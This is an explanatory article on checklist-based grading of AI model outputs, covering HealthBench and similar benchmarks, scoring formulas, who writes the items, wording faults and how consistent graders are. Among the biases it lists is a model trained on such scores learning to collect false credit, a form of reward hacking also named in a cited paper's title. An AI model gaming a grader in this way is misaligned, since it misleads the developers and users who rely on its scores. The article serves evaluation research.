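# Checklist-Based Grading of AI Model Outputs and Its Measurement Biases

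## How a checklist turns a response into a score

Checklist-based grading evaluates an AI model's writing in three steps. An evaluator breaks response quality into a list of short items, a grader decides whether the response meets each item, and a formula combines those decisions into one number. The grader can be a person but is now usually another AI model. Most papers call the list a rubric and its items criteria. Developers use the method to compare language models (AI models that read and write text) on open-ended work such as medical advice, essays and summaries. More recently, they have also used the scores to train models.

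The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall verdict on the response. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several dimensions separately, such as fluency or accuracy. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the response. Checklists are atomic rubrics, so the grader answers yes or no to each item without having to rate quality numerically.

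### From prompt to score

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation of an OpenAI medical benchmark, gives a worked example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The model under test gives the reasons for insulin, advises her on checking her blood sugar, mentions that modern pens have very fine needles, and reminds her to follow her doctor's dosing instructions.

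The checklist for this conversation has six items, each with a weight, which is the number of points it adds or subtracts. Four are positive: explaining why a patient might need insulin (5 points), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing the fear of needles (6), and sending her to a healthcare provider for dosing (4). Two are negative: making up clinical information (-8) and explaining things in overly technical terms (-2). The positive items here are presence items, which reward a response for containing something. The negative ones are absence items, which reward it for avoiding something. They are also reverse-keyed, so a "yes" counts against the response.

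The grading model receives the conversation, the response and a single checklist item, and returns a verdict of met or not met. It grades each item in a separate call, so a conversation with 10 to 20 items takes 10 to 20 calls. In this case, the grader marks the four positive items as met and the two negative ones as not met, so the response earns all 22 available points and scores 1.0.

Once the last checklist item has a verdict, the score is calculated from the verdicts and item weights without another look at the response. A mistaken verdict therefore counts at the item's full weight.

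### Why evaluators adopted checklists

A mathematics problem has a final answer and a program has tests it must pass, but a reply to a frightened patient has no answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason checklists spread to medicine, science and instruction following. Evaluators could already grade without a key by asking for an overall rating, say from 1 to 5, or by showing a grader two responses and asking which was better.

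Overall ratings and pairwise comparisons both had known faults. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, object that an overall rating is opaque, since nobody can tell from a 3 what went wrong, and that the number of comparisons needed to compare every model with every other grows with the square of the number of models. They add that evaluators struggle to agree when a response does only part of what the user asked. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, point out that different AI graders give quite different ratings on a 1-to-5 scale and have difficulty telling good texts apart. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a software library for building checklists, adds that yes/no items avoid position bias, a grader's tendency to favour a response because of its place in a pair.

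In one InFoBench example, the user wants ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each opening with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Qin and colleagues turn this request into eight questions. One is whether each review is just one sentence long, and a single two-sentence review gets a "no". This method is appealing because if a model scores seven out of eight, anyone can look up the item it missed.

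Another item in the same benchmark asks whether a questionnaire is helpful to hotel guests writing reviews. Qin and colleagues concede that people will not easily agree on what "helpful" means. Using a checklist therefore still requires judgement within individual items. Some items are nearly mechanical to check, while others are small overall ratings answered yes or no.

### From InFoBench to HealthBench

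InFoBench appeared in January 2024, with 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. Subject experts wrote each instruction together with its questions, and a second expert checked them. The score is the number of items met divided by the number of items. Qin and colleagues pool the items across the whole benchmark before dividing, so instructions with longer checklists count for more. The harder set contains 248 of the 500 instructions but 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so about half of the instructions account for about 69% of the score's weight.

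CheckEval followed in March 2024 and grades summaries and dialogue. In Lee and colleagues' method, people choose the dimensions of quality and write seed questions. A language model expands these into a longer list, then removes questions that overlap and any for which "yes" would not indicate a better text, which rules out reverse-keyed items. All items have equal weight, so 15 yeses out of 20 give a score of 0.75. To save money, the grader answers several questions in one call, which made no noticeable difference in a pilot experiment.

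A benchmark can also use a checklist without adding up its items. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has 1,024 difficult tasks selected from real conversations between users and chatbots. Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which two language models drafted and people reviewed. The grader reads the checklist, writes out the response's strengths and weaknesses, and then gives one rating from 1 to 10. The checklist guides the assessment, but no formula calculates the rating from its items, so a response could fail half the questions and still get an 8.

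HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, introduced expert-written items with signed weights on a large scale. OpenAI describes the task as giving the best possible response to the user's last message, as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for them, with a median of 11 per conversation. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper alternative. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* says the benchmark covers 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

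Each HealthBench item is worth between -10 and +10 points and has a tag for the kind of behaviour it concerns: completeness (39% of items), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) or instruction following (4%). The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, missing context and responding under uncertainty. OpenAI also published a subset of 1,000 hard conversations and another of 3,671 built around 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed.

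OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 as the grader, and The Decoder reports that its verdicts matched physicians' about as well as physicians' verdicts match each other. Other teams use different graders. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini by default, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses GPT-4. Two published HealthBench scores may therefore come from different graders even when the items and weights are the same. OpenAI still uses HealthBench as one of the evaluations for tracking its progress in health, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

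*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) later used checklist scores to train models on tasks without an answer key. The scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each item had an automatically generated label, and the researchers set each label's weight by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They also tried a variant in which the grader sees the items but gives a single rating from 1 to 10, much as in WildBench.

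### Two formulas for the same verdicts

When some items carry negative weights, evaluators have to decide how much credit to give a response for avoiding a fault, and there are two common answers. Let $w_j$ be the weight of item $j$, and let $v_j$ be the grader's verdict, which is 1 for met and 0 for not met. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive weights, and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights.

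Formula (a), the HealthBench formula, adds the points of all met items, penalties included, and divides by the positive points alone:

$$S_a = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{P}$$

Formula (b), which Mahmoud and colleagues use for training, gives credit for positive items met and for negative items avoided, and divides by all the points at stake:

$$S_b = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j v_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-v_j)}{P+N}$$

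A hypothetical checklist for a parent's question about a toddler's fever gives a response 5 points for naming the warning signs that call for urgent care, 3 for asking the child's age, and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature. It subtracts 4 points if the response gives a drug dose without asking the child's weight. Here $P$ is 10 and $N$ is 4.

| Response | Formula (a) | Formula (b) |
|---|---|---|
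| Meets all three items, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets the first two, no penalty | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Meets the first two, incurs the penalty | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Empty response | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Meets nothing, incurs the penalty | -0.40 | 0.00 |

The third row scores (5 + 3 - 4) / 10 under formula (a) and (5 + 3 + 0) / 14 under formula (b). The reckless dose lowers the score by 0.40 under (a) but by only 0.29 under (b). An empty response scores 0.29 under (b), because it contains no reckless dose.

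For any one checklist, the two formulas rank responses identically, because $S_b = (P \cdot S_a + N)/(P+N)$ is a linear rescaling of $S_a$. But the amount of rescaling depends on how many penalty points the checklist has, so the formulas can rank models differently when scores are averaged over many prompts. Suppose one prompt has 10 positive points and no penalties, and another has 10 positive points and 10 penalty points. Model A beats model B by 2 points on the first prompt and loses by 3 on the second. Under formula (a), B is ahead overall because it leads by 0.3 on the second prompt and trails by 0.2 on the first. Under formula (b), B's lead on the second prompt is only 0.15, so A is ahead overall.

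Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench verdicts both ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model they started with, scored 0.212 under (a) and 0.474 under (b) before training, and 0.308 and 0.539 after. The saved training stages ranked in the same order under both formulas. But the improvement was 45% of the starting score under (a) and 14% under (b), so a reported relative gain means little unless the formula is given.

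Formula (a) can also give a negative score, and evaluators disagree about how to handle one. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding. The response mentions fluid resuscitation (7 points) but misses the items for calling for help at once (10) and for a specific dose of clotting factor (8). It also loses 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help, so it scores -3 out of 25, or -0.12. Because that penalty is for an omission, an empty response would also incur it and would score -0.40. An empty response scores zero, as in the invented example, only when penalties apply to things a response says.

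*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes the official HealthBench protocol as keeping negative scores, averaging all conversations with equal weight, and then clipping the average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode clips each response's score before averaging. For two responses scored 0.8 and -0.4, the official protocol gives 0.2 and the pseudocode gives 0.4. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 on the hard subset for their own medical assistant and compare it with a published 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If they ran the code as printed, some of that lead may come from the clipping, but the two figures alone don't show how much.

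Zheng and colleagues depart further from both formulas. Their Chinese medical benchmark gives each of 2,500 cases exactly 30 items of equal weight, and a response earns nothing until it meets 10 of them, roughly the average for physicians' answers. The tenth item met and each one after it earn 1/21 of full credit. They set this threshold to avoid rewarding responses that meet scattered items but leave out the substance of the case. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the items and scored 32.9% on this measure. Because the weights are equal, a dangerous omission counts the same as a minor one, and Zheng and colleagues leave severity weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

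### What the number should measure

In psychometrics, the science of measurement by tests, the construct is the underlying quality an evaluator wants to measure, such as clinical skill or harmfulness. Nobody observes it directly, so evaluators use the checklist items as a stand-in.

Reliability is how consistently repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. Lee and colleagues, for example, check whether different grading models give the same scores. Validity is how well the score reflects the construct. A test can be reliable without being valid. A grader that answered "yes" to every item would be perfectly consistent, but on the fever checklist it would give every response 0.60 under formula (a), including the empty one.

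Bias, meaning error that pushes scores in a particular direction, can enter at many points between the prompt and the published figure:

- The checklist may leave out something that matters, or include things that do not.
- The wording of an item may change the verdict even when the requirement stays the same.
- The grader may tend to say yes whatever the question (acquiescence bias), or tend to say no.
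- A general impression of the response may spill over into verdicts on separate items (the halo effect), and one verdict may sway the next.
- Two items may cover the same ground, so that one merit or fault counts twice.
- The weights may not match how much each item matters.
- The formula may reward silence, hide negative scores or favour long checklists.
- A longer response has more chances to meet presence items.
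- A model trained on the score may learn to collect false credit, verdicts of "met" that a better grader would refuse.
- Readers may take the score as a measure of a construct, such as safety, that the items barely touch.

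## Who writes the items, and whether itemizing improves grading

A response can earn credit only for what the checklist's writer thought to include. HealthBench relied on physicians, and *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly careful procedure for general prompts. Two annotators separately wrote 2 to 10 yes/no items for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only the items both supported. The annotators did not see the responses, so they could not tailor the items to an answer they liked. They also had to cover requirements the user left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly visitors.

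Writing checklist items takes a lot of expert time, so many evaluators now have a model write them, often the same model that does the grading.

### What models miss and invent

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write checklists for 300 HealthBench prompts and compared them with the ones physicians had written. Given only the prompt, the model missed 56% of the physicians' items, and 56% of the items it wrote matched nothing on the physicians' lists. These figures depend on how similar two items must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, the unmatched share of the model's items falls to 9%. An unmatched item may also be a good one that the physicians overlooked.

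In one prompt, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wrote 14 items, including specific steps for heavy bleeding and a prolapsed umbilical cord. The model wrote 10, most of them general, such as transferring her urgently, listing the warning signs and contacting emergency services.

The model also gave some items the wrong sign. Five of its ten items describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as avoiding home management of complications (-5). If a grader applied the items literally, a response that did everything right would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Mistakes like this may explain why the model's checklists gave the physicians' responses an average score of -0.035, while the physicians' items gave them 0.366.

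To address this, Dhole and Agichtein retrieved the 20 most similar prompts and showed the model the physician-written items for those prompts. The missed share fell to 41% and the unmatched share to 42%, though the model wrote more near-duplicates. The rank correlation between scores from the model's items and those from the physicians' items rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Twenty random examples gave a correlation of 0.47 and brought the average score to 0.397, close to the physicians' figure. Examples of any kind seem to teach the model the format, and similar ones seem to help with the content as well.

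A model can also write items from a reference answer, as three of the ready-made methods in *AutoChecklist* do. This makes the items more specific, but they can repeat a mistake in the reference or fail a good response that takes a different approach. Other methods in the library generate stronger and weaker responses and turn the differences between them into items.

*RUBAS* (2026), which covers AI agent safety, compared human-revised checklists for 200 training cases with versions from three models. The human-revised checklists were generally harder to satisfy, which suggests that the reviewers mainly tightened items that were vague or too lenient.

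### How much the author matters

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on grading using 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already picked the one they preferred. A grader using items it wrote itself chose the preferred response about 27 percentage points less often than one using the human-written items.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated the test with newer graders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the preferred response 61.1% of the time with no checklist and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. The open model GPT-OSS-120B went from 55.2% with no checklist to 59.0% with its own and 83.1% with a human-written one, which put it 22 points above GPT-5.4 with no checklist.

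The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also tested some of the human-written items on other responses, which the models could not do.

On the safety pairs, GPT-OSS-120B scored 60.0% without a checklist, 48.8% with its own, and 92.5% with one written by humans. Safety makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap of more than 40 points between the two checklists is unlikely to be due to chance.

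Sun and colleagues think that models write items describing good responses in general, such as clarity and completeness, which both responses in a close pair will meet. They instead use about 36,600 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A model proposes items that tell the two apart, and training keeps the useful ones. Further rounds add items to catch deliberately flawed answers. A selector then picks six items for each new prompt. With these items, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%, almost level with the human items, although it trailed on safety (83.8% against 92.5%). The training pairs come from one of the datasets that also supplied the benchmark, but they removed overlapping text first.

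### Does a checklist improve grading?

Early results were favourable. In 2024, Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, a method in which a model turns each instruction into yes/no questions, and found that using these questions brought a grader's scores closer to human ones.

Lee and colleagues tested CheckEval with 12 graders against G-Eval, an older method in which the grader just gives a rating. On summaries, CheckEval's scores correlated better with human ratings for all 12 graders, by between 0.01 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 0.27 (Mistral-Small). On dialogue, it did better for ten graders and worse for two. CheckEval also beat a version of G-Eval that includes a written explanation, for 11 of the 12 graders on summaries. This comparison matters because standard G-Eval doesn't let the grader reason, which might have explained part of the gain. People chose the finer dimensions behind CheckEval's questions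 because models confused coherence with fluency when they tried to choose them.

CheckEval also raised agreement between graders by 0.45 on average. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports with 2,593 items, model graders agreed with people more on yes/no verdicts (macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76) than when they could also give partial credit (0.53 to 0.57). Macro F1 averages accuracy-like scores over the possible verdicts. Random guessing would get roughly 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three, so much of this difference may come from having fewer options.

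The *AutoChecklist* library tested TICK more recently. GPT-5-mini wrote checklists for 100 prompts, and GPT-5 used them to grade two responses to each. The response people preferred scored higher in 75 cases, lower in 10 and the same in 15. On 100 authors' replies to peer reviewers, checklist scores matched the reviewers' ratings much less closely, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.27. GPT-5 did not grade the same texts without a checklist in either test, so the results show that checklist scores partly agree with human judgments, but not that the checklist improved the grading.

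### A test with and without checklists

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, made that comparison. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- a baseline prompt for precise yes/no items that stay close to the request;
- the same prompt, plus an instruction to consider likely answers, which for a calculus problem gave an item on whether the derivative came to 4x + 5;
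- a checklist half as long as the baseline;
- one and a half times as long;
- self-revision, in which the model rated the baseline checklist, commented on it and rewrote it;
- TICK's prompt, without its examples.

The graders were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared 885 pairs of responses and rated another 250 responses from 1 to 5. Each grader judged every case ten times, swapping the order of the responses in each pair after five. With a checklist, the grader answered yes, no or not applicable to each item and then gave its own overall verdict. The study therefore tests a checklist as a guide to judgement, as in WildBench, and does not test how well summing the points would have worked.

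Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that checklists help mainly when a grader is unsure. They first collected ten verdicts from each grader without a checklist, and added a checklist only if the verdicts disagreed enough. When graders compared pairs of outputs, a seven-to-three split counted as an inconsistency of 3, and they tried thresholds from 1 to 5. When graders gave ratings, they measured disagreement by the standard deviation.

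In pairwise comparisons, selective checklist use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of six methods and eight graders. Chance would produce two or three at 95% confidence, although the combinations share the same data and are not independent tests. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B benefited with all six methods, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four graders showed no significant effect with any method. On ratings, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

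No method of writing the items was best in every case. Anticipating answers worked best for GPT-4o on pairs, TICK's prompt for three of the open models, and self-revision for two others. GPT-4o did worst with self-revision, worse even than with no checklist. But six of the eight graders did worst on pairs with no checklist, so having a checklist usually helped when choosing between two responses.

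### Good items that predict nothing

To find out which items helped, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Qwen2.5-7B grade again. Let $\bar s_{\text{human}}$ be the average human score, $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ the grader's average with the full checklist, and $\bar s_{\text{without}}$ its average with one item missing. The effect of removing the item is

$$\Delta = |\bar s_{\text{human}} - \bar s_{\text{all}}| - |\bar s_{\text{human}} - \bar s_{\text{without}}|$$

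Suppose people gave a response 4.0, and the grader gave it 3.2 using every checklist item and 3.5 with one item removed. Then $\Delta$ is 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3, so including that item moved the grader's score further from the human score.

In the checklists that made the grader less accurate, about 40% of the items lowered its accuracy, on both the pairs and the ratings. For most items the effect was small. Furuhashi and colleagues read 204 of the most harmful items and judged more than 85% of them perfectly usable. Of those, 77% overlapped with items that people had written.

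They conclude that the human scores may be flawed. The three experts who rated the 250 responses did not agree well, with an agreement coefficient of 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones. Another three experts might have given different ratings, so a sound item could look harmful just because it moves the grader away from an arbitrary score. People giving an overall rating may also pay little attention to a requirement that they would list if asked for criteria.

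But unreliable ratings cannot be the whole explanation. Human annotators agreed on the pairs more than 90% of the time, yet the share of harmful items was about the same on the pairs (42.0%) as on the ratings (40.7%). The grader in this analysis was a 7-billion-parameter model, which may have misjudged good items or given them too much weight in its final verdict.

Some items were also reasonable but went beyond the request. In one case, a user asked which programming language a line of code was in. The experts rated the response 5, as did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist. Qwen2.5-7B gave a lower rating when it used a checklist that covered whether the response recognised the printf function and the form of the conditional as typical of C, although the user had not requested an explanation.

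### RAND's comparison of five methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also tested summed verdicts in a comparison of five grading methods. The simplest method gives the grader the full scoring guide and gets a score in one call. In the list-of-items method, the grader judges each item in a separate call and a program adds up the points, as in HealthBench. Criteria decomposition is for guides without ready-made items. A model breaks the guide into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using 85 synthetic responses. In the fourth method, a model rewrites the guide, and in the fifth, software tunes the prompt on synthetic responses.

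Experts had already scored the test material, which consisted of 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives each grader's average distance from the expert score as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. Each cell lists the single-call result first, then the itemized result.

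| Material and itemized method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, decomposition | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.136 / 0.180 |
| Harmful requests, decomposition | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.133 / 0.387 |
| Biology answers, list of items | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.263 / 0.155 |
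| DNA orders, list of items | 0.038 / 0.086 | 0.041 / 0.086 | 0.045 / 0.076 | 0.105 / 0.131 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

Itemizing increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were the smaller models grading biology answers, and the confidence intervals overlap in all three, though only slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models, unlike larger ones, have trouble applying many criteria at once. The other two methods did not do better overall. Rewriting the guide raised the error on harmful requests to about 0.44 or more for every grader, and prompt tuning raised GPT-4o's error on essays from 0.119 to 0.333.

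Decomposition hurt grading most on harmful requests. Each human grader made a single decision about whether the model carried out the harmful behaviour, and a weighted sum of nine subcriteria predicts that decision only indirectly. The essay experts also gave one overall score, which may favour a grader that does the same.

The biology comparison is different because the experts' guide for each question was itself a list of 1 to 22 items, and the single-call grader had that list too. The comparison therefore tests whether to judge the items together or separately, and provides little evidence on whether to have items at all. Dev and colleagues used no reasoning models, and their graders are now old, so the figures may not apply to current graders.

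Other material in the grader's prompt can matter more than the checklist. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, removed the scoring guide, the list of traits and the reference text from a grader's prompt and tested how well the grader still matched human preferences. A good reference text made the biggest difference, with a gain of 36% on one of the four kinds of task.

### Checking items before use

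Because grading depends so much on the items, it makes sense to check them first. Educational testers have long done this with item-objective congruence, a rating of how well each item serves each objective of a test. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checklists. GPT-5.5 plays five experts, who propose objectives for the task and weight each one. They then rate every item against every objective from 0 to 3. Their average rating for item $i$ and objective $j$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is $R_{ij}$.

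With $M$ items, the relevance of the checklist is the average of each item's best match:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \max_j R_{ij}$$

A checklist can score well on this and still neglect an objective, so Aich and colleagues also calculate how much of the score goes to each objective, $A_j \propto \sum_i s_i R_{ij}$, where $s_i$ is item $i$'s share of the total weight. They then compare the result with the weights the experts intended.

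In a hypothetical version of the toddler's fever checklist from the previous section, the writer forgot the penalty for a reckless dose. Its objectives are spotting an emergency (40%), safe dosing (40%) and practical care (20%).

| Item | Share of weight | Emergency | Dosing | Practical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the child's age | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
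| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Relevance is (1 + 0.67 + 1) / 3, or 0.89, so every item seems to belong. But 70% of the score goes to the emergency objective, 20% to practical care and only 10% to safe dosing, which should have 40%. Checking these shares reveals the missing item before anyone grades a response.

A weakness of such averages is that merging several items into one raises the weighted relevance score, because the merged item relates to more objectives.

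Aich and colleagues also had the five simulated experts, all played by one model, vote on whether each item was essential. In 10 of the 48 checklists by human experts that they could score this way, items worth more points tended to be less essential. Checklists written by people therefore need checking too, although the simulated experts may share the model's blind spots.

To test whether such measures can identify a fault, they planted 720 known faults in 60 expert-written checklists. In the main test, a simple classifier using 17 measures picked the right fault out of eight 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the checklists directly, did so 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged checklists as sound. The comparison favours the classifier, which had the change in each measure from the undamaged version, while Claude saw one checklist at a time. An evaluator with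 a newly written checklist also has no undamaged version to compare it against.

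## How the wording of an item changes the verdict

An item can serve the right objective and still leave graders unsure what satisfies it. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used five AI models to check for such faults in the 1,135 physician-written items of HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench based on real clinicians' chats. GPT-5.4 marked 29.6% of the items as compound and 40.7% as subjective, but a majority of the five models did so for only 11.3% and 16.4%. The models also disagreed about which items were faulty, so the true rates are uncertain.

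### Four wording faults

Suppose a man on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A good reply warns him that taking both drugs raises his risk of bleeding and advises him to ask a doctor or pharmacist.

A compound item combines requirements that a response can meet separately. With the item "The response is accurate and well written", a grader cannot record that a reply is accurate but rambling. One grader may answer no because the reply fails half the item, while another may answer yes because it is accurate. An evaluator can fix this by splitting the item into "is accurate" and "is well written".

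Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is "well written" because the phrase doesn't specify what to look for in the text. "The first sentence answers the question" is narrower, but two people reading the same reply will nearly always agree on it. To write the narrower item, the evaluator has to decide which features of good writing matter here instead of leaving that decision to the grader.

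If a checklist item doesn't set a threshold, each grader has to supply its own. For example, "Adequately explains the warning signs of bleeding" doesn't define "adequately", so a more precise item would be "Names at least two warning signs of bleeding". In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how much thresholds affect verdicts by having graders apply written safety policies to records of an AI agent's actions. When they switched from strict wording ("any violation") to lenient wording ("clear and significant violations"), between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader, and almost all of those went from unsafe to safe. The share would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Weng and colleagues deliberately picked many borderline records.

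Even a strong grader can pass an item that was only partly met. In a case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an item called for merging similar software tests into one test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 marked it as met because the programmer had merged some of the tests, although others still repeated each other. Adding the word "all" to the item might have prevented the mistake.

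A reply can meet the item "Mentions drug interactions" just by naming the topic. Even dangerous advice such as "Ibuprofen has no known interactions with warfarin" would meet it. A better item states what the reply must convey: "Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone taking warfarin." Some evaluators put this safeguard in the grader's instructions instead. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, the grader must reject statements that are too general or that match an item only after several steps of inference. A reply must also cover every part of a compound item, but not every example listed after "such as."

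Evaluators can make an item too specific. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, includes a chest-pain case in which the original item required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses from 18 models met it. When the item was changed to require the Japanese number, 119, 48 did. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number. If the evaluator only cares that the user gets emergency help, the item shouldn't require the number.

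### One requirement per item

The usual advice is to test one thing per item. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software library for checklist grading, takes this rule from educational testing, along with the rules that each item should describe behaviour a grader can observe and bear on the quality being tested. The library grades each item in a separate call, but it can't detect whether an item tests only one thing, so whoever writes the items has to enforce that rule.

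Splitting an item into smaller ones changes the scores of partly successful responses. Suppose a 6-point item lists three pieces of advice and is split into three 2-point items, one for each piece. If the original item requires all three, a response with two of them scores 0 before the split and 4 after it. If the original requires at least one, a response with only one scores 6 before the split and 2 after it.

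Dixit and Hosseini split "at least one" and "all of" items in HealthBench Professional and had the same grader mark the same responses again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" items lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, and splitting the "all of" items raised them by 18.9 points. Splitting both types lowered benchmark averages by less than 3 points and did not change the ranking of the six models they compared. The effects are reversed for penalties. In MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one" items are penalties, splitting raised scores slightly for most models.

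Splitting an item into several does not necessarily make the scores better. It suits requirements that are all necessary, but real alternatives belong in one item. If a doctor could reasonably recommend any one of three drugs, for example, a response shouldn't have to list them all.

Having more items also means more grading calls. LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark in the study, has 16,702 items. Dixit and Hosseini's program found 4,310 compound items and split them into 9,989, which would add 34% to the number of calls if each item is graded separately. Using more graders multiplies the number of verdicts needed. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,586 verdicts to grade three research systems on 65 questions with two graders.

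Splitting an item can also remove context. If "gives a dose and adjusts it for the patient's kidney function" becomes "gives a dose" and "adjusts the dose for kidney function", a response can meet the first item with a dose that doesn't account for the patient's kidneys. Chen and colleagues describe more generally how some items make sense only if the response has met another one, a dependence that a plain weighted sum doesn't capture. An evaluator can preserve the context by keeping the condition inside the item, as in "gives a dose suited to the patient's reduced kidney function".

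Clearer items may not bring graders closer to human judgments. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of scoring guides on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other parts had almost no effect, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed parts. But agreement with expert ratings did not measurably change, and on HealthBench neither kind of agreement improved. The experts had used the original guide, and a rewrite can resolve an ambiguity differently from how they understood it.

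*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to the scoring guide significantly improved automated graders' agreement with people, though the benefit depended on the subject and the grader.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

A grader should reach the same verdict under two wordings that mean the same thing. Many graders sometimes change their verdict even when the wording stays the same, so researchers have to separate this variation from the effect of rewording. In *JHealthBench-L*, regrading the same responses with identical items changed 7.3% of verdicts.

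Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, corrected for this noise in a test of 25 graders on 880 cases. Each grader saw every case under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a request to answer yes or no. It also saw each instruction a second time, unchanged. The cost of rewording is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}$$

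where $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of cases in which the two wordings got the same verdict, and $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the share in which the repeated wording did. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, agreed with itself on all the factual statements when the wording stayed the same and on 95.6% when it changed, so its $\Delta$ was -0.044.

On average, rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 0.057 for judging factual statements, 0.045 for choosing the response people preferred, and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, since the loss fell to 0.074 when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low. On the factual task, which is the closest to a checklist, rewording changed about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond the usual noise.

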